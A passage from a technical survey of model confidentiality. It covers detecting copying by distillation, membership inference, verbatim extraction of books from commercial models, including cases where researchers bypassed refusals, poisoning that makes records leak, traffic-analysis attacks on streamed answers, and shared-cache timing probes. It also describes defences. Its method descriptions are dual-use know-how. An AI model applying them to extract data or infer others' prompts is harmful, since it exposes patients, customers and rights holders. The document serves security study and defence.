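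The October benchmark tested the same detector on batches of only 50 queries. It caught every batch from QEDKS, a copying method that generates its own questions and follow-ups, but none from SeqKD, which sends prompts from a fixed list. About 80% of that list consisted of real users' requests to chatbots, so the copier looked much like an ordinary customer. Another detector, SEAT, caught 100% of the QEDKS batches and 5% of the SeqKD batches, while PRADA caught 0% and 5%. PRADA also raised a false alarm on one batch out of four, too few to estimate its false-alarm rate reliably. Larger batches might have helped against SeqKD, but a copier who already has suitable ordinary questions can make its traffic look normal at any batch size.

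### Making the answers less useful

A provider can also alter the answers it sends to a suspected copier. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the scores returned to a flagged account. If the noise has variance σ², averaging M answers to the same query reduces it to σ²/M, so a copier who wants a quarter of the variance must pay for four queries. The provider can make averaging useless by always adding the same noise to the same input. The mathematical guarantee covers only the recovery of scores for a single input, but a copier trains on many inputs, and some of the noise may cancel out across them.

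Caliber's designers suggest that providers could flag accounts more readily, because a wrongly flagged customer would get slightly worse answers instead of a ban. This reasoning does not suit the hospital, because beyond the mildest settings the noise changes some of the predicted labels, and a wrongly flagged clinic could receive wrong diagnoses without knowing it.

The advisory recommends similar measures for language models. According to Help Net Security, providers can limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style of answers, or send suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. The last measure is model substitution, and a provider that does this to an innocent customer breaches the service integrity it owes them unless the contract allows it. Other users of a reseller's accounts would also get the weaker model.

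Diao and colleagues try to avoid harming honest customers. Their system does not change the model but reuses the random numbers that select its words. When several accounts ask similar questions, their first questions all share one set of numbers, their second questions share another, and so on. A customer with one account sees answers with exactly the usual probabilities, while someone using 50 accounts gets many near-duplicates. In the simplest version of the system, the copier's expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of queries per account. Without the defence, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), where K is the number of accounts. With 50 accounts, the defence makes the error bound about seven times larger.

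The measured effect was smaller. Llama-3.1-8B reached 62.72% on the mathematics test instead of 73.39%, so it kept almost two-thirds of its gain. The defence is also weaker if a copier asks about many subjects or sends all its similar questions from one account.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three other ways of altering answers. ADS steers the model towards words that make poor training data, DOGe retrains part of the model for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting rewords the finished answer. The table gives the copy's average accuracy on general tests after 1,000 queries. SODA, the third copying method, trains the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own.

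| Copying method | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

The largest reduction was 3.5 percentage points, and two of the nine copies improved slightly. These results show that a defence's success against one copying method is poor evidence that it will work against another. The tests used open models and small numbers of queries, so they don't show how the defences would perform against a campaign of millions of queries.

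### Proving that a model is a copy

A provider that cannot prevent copying might still want to prove it afterwards. One approach is to watermark the model's answers with a hidden statistical pattern that a model trained on them should inherit. The benchmark tested three such schemes, and none worked consistently. One of them, Radioactivity, detected a pattern in a QEDKS copy that would arise by chance about once in 40 million cases, but it gave practically the same result for a copy trained on answers without the watermark. A provider that relied on this test could accuse a company whose training data contained no watermark.

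A copier can also weaken a watermark by rewording the answers before training on them. Translating them into French and back moved the Radioactivity score closer to that of an unmarked copy, but reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.05% to 48.62%. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, though it made the copy's answers much less like the original's.

DuFFin, another method in the benchmark, does not alter the original model's answers. It gives a suspect model 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often its answers match the original's. The researchers compared three known copies with four models that had not been trained on the original's answers. The copy scored higher in only 2 of the 12 pairings, whereas guessing would give about 6. Two models from the original's developer scored highest, so the test may be better at detecting models from the same family than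 at detecting copies.

### Breach of confidentiality or breach of contract

Zhou and colleagues define model confidentiality as keeping the parameters, architecture and similar secrets from disclosure "beyond the intended interface". Recovering a model's final layer clearly violates this. OpenAI sold log-probabilities and logit bias as features, but it never intended to sell the width of its models. It would still be a breach if the contract did not mention extraction, because the attacker obtains information the owner was keeping secret.

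Distillation is harder to classify because a copier who trains on ordinary answers receives only what the provider agreed to sell, and the same answers would be harmless if a customer only read them. Zhou and colleagues list imitation as an attack on confidentiality. The best argument for this is that secrecy protects a model's value, and a good enough copy destroys that value even if the parameters stay secret. However, this argument would also make building a rival model by any other means a breach of confidentiality. It seems more accurate to call imitation through permitted queries a breach of contract, where the contract forbids it, and to treat using false identities and evading regional restrictions as separate wrongs.

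Hidden reasoning is an exception because providers withhold it. According to ExecutiveGov, the advisory describes attempts to extract it, including by prompt injection. A customer who succeeds has obtained something the interface was supposed to conceal, which breaches confidentiality under Zhou and colleagues' definition.

The distinction affects which remedies are available. Providers can remove a feature that leaks parameters, as Google and OpenAI partly did, but they cannot stop selling answers. A contract can forbid a customer to train on those answers, but a company that buys access through a chain of resellers may have no contract with the provider. The hospital is in a stronger position than Anthropic because it can sell only to clinics it has identified and write the restriction into each agreement. It would still need evidence that a rival model was copied from its own.

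## Recovering training data from a model's answers

A clinic that queries the hospital's model may be more interested in the records used to train it than in the model itself. The patients in those records may never have heard of the service. Trying to recover the records is an attack on the confidentiality of training data at inference time, and Zhou and colleagues list it among the aims of an attacker who can only send queries. Some training code hides records in a model on purpose, but ordinary training can also leave traces of them, so the attack may be possible even when the hospital, its contractor and the provider are all honest.

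Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training set, while extraction means recovering the content of a record the attacker does not have.

### Telling whether a record was in the training set

Membership in the training set can be sensitive even though the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was used to train it also learns that the patient has the disease.

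Membership inference concerns only the extra risk to people in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, distinguish this risk from what a model reveals about people in general, which no useful model can avoid. For example, if a model shows that a visible trait often accompanies a disease, an observer can draw conclusions about everyone with the trait, including people whose records were not in the training data.

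The attack relies on models often giving more confident answers on their training examples than on new ones. The attacker needs to know what that difference looks like, and finds out by imitation:

1. The attacker collects or generates records that resemble the hidden training data.
2. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on some of these records, using the same commercial service if its algorithm is secret.
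3. The attacker queries each shadow model with records from its training set and with others, and labels the answers "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart, then applies it to the target model's answers.

Shokri and colleagues uploaded 10,000 shopping records to Google's and Amazon's services, which built models that sorted shoppers into 100 types. They tested the attack on equal numbers of members (records used in training) and non-members. The attack found nearly all the members. Precision is the share of flagged records that were members, and its median across the types was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's in its default setting.

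Google's model was correct on 99.9% of its training records but only 65.6% of new ones. Such a gap is a sign of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely. Amazon's model had an even larger gap but leaked less, so overfitting was not the only cause of the leak. The number of possible labels also mattered. When Google's service sorted shoppers into two types instead of 100, the attack's precision fell to 50.5%, about the same as guessing. This early attack would therefore have worked poorly against a model that reports only "tumour" or "healthy".

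The attack's precision was 65.7% against a model that Google trained on records of hospital stays in Texas to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. The researchers tested defences on their own model, trained on the same records. Returning only the predicted label reduced the attack's accuracy from 83% to 73%. Regularization reduced it to 66% and raised the model's accuracy from 55% to 56%. Stronger regularization reduced the attack's accuracy to 52%, but the model's accuracy fell to 35%.

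### Why a high average can mislead

A precision of 94% depends on half of the tested records being members of the training set. If the attack found every member, it must also have flagged about 6.4% of non-members, since 1 / 1.064 is about 94%. Suppose a clinic runs the attack on 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the hospital's training set. At these rates, it would flag all 1,000 members and about 6,300 others, so only about 14% of those flagged would be members.

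An attack's average accuracy can also hide a serious threat. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is dangerous. The researchers therefore recommend measuring how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only a small share of non-members, such as 0.1%. By this measure, a simple attack with 60% average accuracy found no members.

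Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), allows for some records being easier to predict than others. It trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without, and converts each model's confidence p in the correct label into a score:

φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the scores for a patient's scan are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 6 when the scan was in the training set and 3 when it was not. The hospital's model gives the scan a confidence of 99.6%, which is a score of 5.5. That score is e³, or about 20, times as likely if the scan was in the training set as if it was not. This is strong evidence, but if only 1% of candidates are members, it raises the probability of membership to just 17%.

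At low false-positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many members of the training set as earlier attacks. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested it on models trained on image and shopping data, under conditions that were harder for the attacker. They trained the target models with standard methods against overfitting, did not let the attacker set thresholds using the target's own training data, and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members. The attack's precision, which had been near perfect, often fell sharply. The attack also identified different records as the most exposed when they repeated the training. A hospital that tests its model only once could therefore miss some of the patients most at risk.

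### The dispute over language models

Early studies reported fairly successful membership inference against large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) challenged these results. They ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training text is public. They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random text from the training data a higher score than a random text from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

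Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers usually train a language model on a huge collection and show it each text about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Non-members also often share wording with members. In Wikipedia passages outside the training set, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

They attribute the earlier successes to a flaw in the tests. Researchers had taken members (texts in the training data) from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so an attack could do well by telling old text from new. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) supports this explanation. It reports that one attack had an AUC of nearly 0.7 on Wikipedia articles from different periods, but about 0.5 when members and non-members came from the same random split.

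This left open whether language models leak little or the attacks were too weak to detect the leak. Strong attacks such as LiRA require many reference models, another name for shadow models, and training even one large language model is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA clearly beat guessing, which shows that the models do leak. Under typical training conditions, however, its AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553.

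The attack was stronger when the model had been trained on the same data repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Fine-tuning often repeats a small data set many times, so this matters to a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on a few thousand patient letters.

It now seems fairly well established that a single document is hard to identify as pretraining data in models of up to a billion parameters, even for an attacker with far more computing power than a clinic. Nobody has run an equally strong test on the largest commercial models. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that existing attacks can work when they combine evidence from several documents. A publisher could therefore test whether a model was trained on its catalogue, but a patient could prove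 little with a single letter.

### Recovering text word for word

A language model has memorised a text if it can reproduce the text from what it learned in training. Memorisation is less closely related to membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, than researchers had assumed. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack marked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, but the researchers could not realistically extract any of them. Even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

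In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from open models. They also made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate, although OpenAI had trained it to behave as a helpful assistant.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured success by near-verbatim recall:

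recall = m / |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the book, and m is the number of those words that the model reproduced in order within long, nearly exact passages. Passages with fewer than 100 matching words did not count, because a short match might be a coincidence. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the main run | Researchers had to bypass a refusal |
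|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. As a check, the researchers tried to extract a novel published after all four models had finished training, and recovered nothing.

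These figures are not a ranking of the providers, because the researchers used different settings for each model and usually report only the most successful run. They are also lower bounds on what the models had memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and a more persistent method recovered more text.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, though the researchers do not attribute this to their report. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

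Refusals can hide memorised text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that after fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table because they include matches as short as five words. In the main experiments, about three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, but some unbroken passages exceeded 460 words, which coincidence cannot explain. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from.

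Recovering a published novel is mainly a copyright issue for its owner, since the text is not confidential, but the same process could expose private text. Most private text is probably at less risk than popular novels, which appear online many times. A patient's letter may appear only once, and research that Liu and colleagues cite found that memorisation increases with the number of copies in the training data.

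### Poisoning the data to make it leak

An attacker who also contributes training data can make somebody else's record easier to detect. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the k most similar training examples. Suppose k = 5, and the partner laboratory has a copy of a patient's scan and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. The laboratory contributes four copies of the scan, two labelled correctly and two incorrectly, and one almost identical scan with the wrong label.

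A single query reveals with certainty whether the hospital's data includes the real scan. If it does, the five closest examples are that scan and the four copies, and the correct label wins three to two. If it doesn't, the almost identical scan is the fifth closest example, and the wrong label wins three to two.

Mislabelled copies also help reveal whether the correctly labelled original was in a neural network's training set, though less neatly. In one experiment on small photographs, a model's confidence that a certain picture showed a ship was above 99.9% whether or not the picture was in the training set. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies to the set, the model's confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% if the original was included and at most 2.4% if it was not.

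Across 250 pictures, adding eight mislabelled copies of each to the training set raised the share of members that the attack found from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If a patient had a 1% prior chance of being in the training set, a positive result would raise that chance to 41% without poisoning and 86% with it. For the 5% of pictures that had been hardest to detect, four copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%.

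In a language model, 64 poisoned sentences reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

In this attack, the laboratory damages the model's behavioural integrity during training by making it likely to misdiagnose the targeted scan, then uses that damage to breach confidentiality at inference time. Cryptography that lets the hospital and the laboratory train a model together without showing each other their data would not prevent this, because the laboratory can follow the protocol exactly and still choose harmful data. However, the laboratory needs the scan, or one very like it, before training starts.

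### Limiting what one record can change

Poisoning of this kind works by increasing one record's influence on the model. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on that influence. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let M be the randomised training procedure. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

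Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including a patient's record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. An attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that the patient was in the data could raise that estimate to at most 6.9%. An attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members could find at most 0.74% of members, compared with the 59% that Tramèr and colleagues reached by poisoning the training data of an unprotected model. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, even if the data set is poisoned.

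With ε = 9, a loose limit of the kind developers often accept, e^ε is about 8,100, so the formula allows an attack to find every member at the same false-positive rate.

To achieve differential privacy, developers usually calculate how each example would move the parameters at each training step, cap the size of that movement, and add random noise to the total. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that handling every example separately takes much more memory and time than ordinary training. It also argues that the method guards against an attacker who has the parameters, whereas customers of a hosted language model see only its outputs. The hospital may therefore spend time and memory on more protection than it needs against a clinic.

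*VaultGemma* (2025) shows the loss of accuracy at a larger scale. Google trained this 1-billion-parameter language model entirely with differential privacy, at ε ≤ 2. The table compares its scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
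| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google's researchers conclude that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older design and training recipe. When the researchers tested about a million training samples, they detected memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model but none in VaultGemma.

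The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or document. Some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times, and the privacy loss adds up across copies. For seven copies of the same sequence, the limit on ε rises to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. A patient whose history fills several sequences has weaker protection for the same reason.

Other parts of a service can undo a model's privacy guarantee. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examines filters that stop a model from repeating its training data. Such a filter has to compare outputs with that data, so a customer who sees it block a sentence may learn that the sentence was in the training set, even if the model reveals almost nothing.

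Deduplication usually reduces memorisation, but it can also invalidate the hospital's differential privacy guarantee. The privacy calculation assumes that one patient changes one training example. Software that removes near-duplicates selects which records to keep by comparing them, so adding one patient's record can change whether several others are kept. To get a correct guarantee, the hospital would have to make deduplication differentially private as well and add its privacy loss to that of training.

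## Who can read a customer's queries

A clinic might send a scan to the hospital's diagnostic model, or a patient's letter to a language model to be summarised. Reading these queries or their answers breaches the customer's confidentiality at inference time and harms the clinic and its patients, even if the model works perfectly.

Someone watching the clinic's internet connection sees only encrypted traffic. Other customers of the same service cannot see that traffic, but they can measure how quickly the service answers their own queries. The provider normally has the text of the clinic's queries. A defence against one of these observers often does not protect against the other two.

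### What encrypted traffic gives away

Online services normally encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. An observer on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider cannot read the packets but can see how large they are and when they arrive. The ciphers that TLS commonly uses add a fixed amount to the length of a message:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

Suppose the hospital's model answers either "tumour" or "healthy". These words have six and seven letters, so the encrypted answers differ by one byte, and an observer who knows the format can read the diagnosis from the packet size. The hospital can fix this by making both answers the same length. Language models are harder to protect because they give long answers and usually stream them, sending each token as soon as the model produces it.

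*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed how packet sizes can reveal the content of a streamed answer. If each packet contains one token and 100 bytes of other data, packets of 103, 105, 102 and 105 bytes contain tokens of 3, 5, 2 and 5 characters. "You have a rash" fits these lengths, counting each space as part of the next word, but so do many other phrases. The researchers therefore trained one language model to guess an answer's first sentence from its token lengths, and another to guess each later sentence from its token lengths and the sentence before it. They trained both on sample answers from the targeted assistant, because assistants tend to repeat stock phrases.

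The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and identified the topic of 55%. It worked on traffic from OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers listed 11 services with the weakness. Cloudflare fixed its service after the researchers contacted it. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), padding and token batching have since made the original method ineffective.

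### Whisper Leak

An observer may be able to learn the topic of a conversation without reading its words. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or described in *Whisper Leak* an attack that tries only to detect whether a conversation is about a chosen topic, and tested it on 28 hosted models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on versions the classifiers had not seen.

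Their main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the target conversations with few false alarms. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The researchers also projected how precise the attack would be if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. The table gives precision for six models at three levels of recall, which is the share of target conversations that the attacker finds.

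| Model | Best score | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

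The 100% precision figures are less certain than they look. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would explain the fall to 10.5% for GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that the test set was about that size. Even with no false alarms in a set that size, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.13%, or 13 in every 10,000 conversations. At that rate, an attacker who found 20% of the target conversations would be right about only 1.5% of the conversations they flagged. Microsoft (2025) acknowledges that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data.

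The attack could also improve, because its score rose with more training data and an observer who watches one person over many conversations has more evidence than a single answer provides. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone has used the attack outside research.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to act or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed message. In tests on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, although the attack still scores higher than it did on Claude 3 Haiku without the padding.

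Random padding leaves the timing unchanged, and it averages out over a long answer. If a provider adds between 0 and 15 characters to each of 400 tokens, the total added will be close to 3,000 characters, with a standard deviation of about 92. For an answer of 1,800 characters, an observer can then usually estimate the length to within about 10%.

The researchers simulated two other defences on OpenAI's version of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Grouping worked much better for most of the other models they tried. Fake packets typically double or triple traffic but don't delay the answer.

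### Attacks on defended services

Providers' defences do not always protect the applications that other companies build on their models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, examined seven common ways of deploying such applications and found only one with a full defence. Their attacker first becomes an ordinary customer of the victim's application and records its own conversations, along with the traffic each one produces. To read a victim's conversation, the attacker retrieves the recorded conversations with the most similar traffic, and a language model drafts text that fits the victim's packet sizes. Another model then guesses the prompt, and the process repeats to improve both the text and the prompt.

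On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. An attempt counted as successful if the text was at least 50% similar to the original in meaning, rather than in wording, so a successful reconstruction could still get a drug or a diagnosis wrong. The attack works better on narrow applications, where an attacker can collect examples resembling most of what the victim might ask.

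Traffic can also reveal what kind of work a customer is doing. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server. A classifier given only the traffic from the model identified which of six kinds of task a new prompt involved, such as summarising or writing code, in 67.4% of cases. Guessing would be right in 16.7% of cases. The classifier identified the model in about 96% of cases.

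The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could identify the team's task in 66.5% to 78% of cases, depending on how the agents were organised. These tests used unprotected streaming, so they don't show how well the attack would work on commercial services that pad their traffic. The observer also knew the list of possible answers in advance.

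### How a shared cache reveals other customers' prompts

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions, so providers save the intermediate results in a cache. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the model skips that part and the first word of the answer arrives sooner. When several customers share a cache, one of them can infer from a fast answer that somebody else recently sent the same text.

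Suppose a clinic's application always sends the same public instructions, followed by a patient's letter. Another customer who knows the instructions could send them with a likely opening for the letter and time the response to test the guess. Guessing in stages greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. For example, a secret with eight parts and four possible values for each has 65,536 combinations, but an attacker who can confirm one part at a time needs at most 32 guesses.

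Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked 17 providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. In each test, a victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if one that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

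The researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI shared a cache between customers for its embedding model, but only within an organisation for the chat model they tested. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers could also infer that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without using later ones, a design detail OpenAI had not published, because reusing the start of a prompt works only in models of this kind.

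### Resellers that merge their customers

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, repeated the audit in late 2025 on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. None of the three providers shared a cache between accounts that connected directly, but all three showed some sharing when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many providers.

By default, OpenRouter uses its own account with each provider, so the provider treats all OpenRouter customers as one. Some providers report how many tokens came from the cache, so attackers did not always need to time responses. In tests, every request that a second OpenRouter customer sent to Groq reused the first customer's cached text, compared with 4.8% of requests to OpenAI. The cache sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

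*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026), a larger study, found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 OpenRouter models tested. Those 12 handled 33.7% of the traffic eligible for the study. The study also tested five open-source programs that companies use to run such gateways, and none separated customers' caches by default.

One test of whether customers share a cache uses four requests. Alice sends a text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If the service reports 0, 2,000, 2,000 and 0 cached tokens, Bob's first request has reused the cache entry created by Alice's. Alice's repeat confirms that the cache was working, and Bob's last request shows that the service does not report every text as cached.

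On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered their own test secret piece by piece over eight consecutive positions. Most attackers would find this harder. A provider may reuse only text above a minimum length, send requests to different servers, or report cached tokens in large blocks. Each wrong guess can also enter the cache and look correct the next time. The researchers regard these obstacles as incidental, not as security measures.

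A reseller cannot always give each customer a separate cache by opening more accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A reseller with 101 customers in one Anthropic organisation must therefore put at least two in the same workspace. It could instead keep customers' text separate in the cache by adding a different label for each customer. If the label comes after the public instructions, customers can still share the cached instructions, and the researchers estimate that costs would rise by only 1.7% to 2.5%.

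### Why hiding the speed-up does not work

Some researchers have proposed sharing the cache but delaying any answer that benefits from it, so that it takes as long as one that doesn't. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that this fails because the saved time speeds up other requests.

A typical server works in steps and processes a limited number of tokens in each. Suppose the limit is 2,000, and an attacker sends a request containing 2,000 tokens of guessed text, followed by several very short requests. If the text is new, it fills the whole step, and the short requests wait for the next. If the text is in the cache, the server skips it and handles the short requests in that step. The attacker can see that the short requests finished a step early, even if the provider holds back the response to the long one.

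Sun and Xiao measured the attacker's advantage, the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of doing so when it is not. In a replay of real traffic at up to half a server's capacity, one guess gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The attack works less well when other customers' requests arrive during the measurement. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the provider would have to add random delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer.

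They also prove, more generally, that any benefit a customer can notice from text somebody else sent reveals something about that text. If nothing may leak, the provider can still save computing power, but customers cannot get faster answers or lower bills from each other's prompts. SafeKV, a system that Zhou and colleagues review, shares only text that seems harmless. It processes up to 2.66 times as many requests as a system with a separate cache for every user, but it has to judge correctly what is sensitive, and attackers can still detect whatever it shares. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for customers who do not trust each other.

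### What the provider can see and keep

A provider that runs an ordinary model must process queries in readable form and may also store them. According to research cited by Zhou and colleagues, language models can infer a person's location or income from ordinary text at much lower cost than a human analyst can, which makes stored conversations more revealing.

Users' conversations can be exposed even if the provider is honest and nobody attacks the service, because a court can override the deletion policy that users rely on. In May 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, with some exceptions, but it still had to keep what it had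 already saved.

The order did not affect business customers whose data OpenAI had agreed not to store, because there was nothing to preserve. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a similar arrangement, called zero data retention, which also covers text sent through its cache. Such agreements protect against later court orders and break-ins, but they do not stop an employee or an intruder from reading a query while the provider processes it. Customers also usually cannot check that the provider has deleted anything.

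### Computing on data the provider cannot read

Cryptography can remove the need for this trust. With homomorphic encryption, the provider computes on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer. With secret sharing, the customer splits each number into random-looking parts and sends each part to a different server.

Suppose the model has to multiply an input of 7 by 3. The customer splits 7 into 12 and −5 and sends one part to each of two servers. They return 36 and −15, which add up to the correct answer, 21. In a real system, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number, so a single part reveals nothing about the input.

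Computing on numbers split between servers is easy only for linear steps. Neural networks also contain steps such as max(0, x), which should leave 7 unchanged. If the servers hold 7 as 12 and −5 and each applies the step separately, they get 12 and 0, which add up to 12. The servers have to exchange several protected messages to get the right result, and a language model needs a huge number of such steps for every token.

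PUMA, the first system of this kind tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, took about five minutes per token, according to Zhou and colleagues. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. Most other tests have used much smaller models. The method could therefore suit a simple diagnostic model, but not a chatbot. PUMA also assumes that its three servers follow the protocol, and systems of this kind generally stop protecting queries if enough of the servers pool their data.

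### Masking queries from the graphics processor

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, combine masking with trusted hardware. Their system, Talaria, gives each customer an isolated virtual machine in the cloud. The provider's ordinary graphics processors do the multiplications that need the model's parameters, but they see only masked inputs:

1. During setup, the isolated machine sends the provider a fixed list of numbers, for example (1, 2). The provider multiplies it by the parameters, say (4, 1), and returns 1·4 + 2·1 = 6.
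2. To process the private input (3, 5), the isolated machine picks a secret number, say 10, and adds 10 × (1, 2). It sends (13, 25).
3. The provider returns 13·4 + 25·1 = 77.
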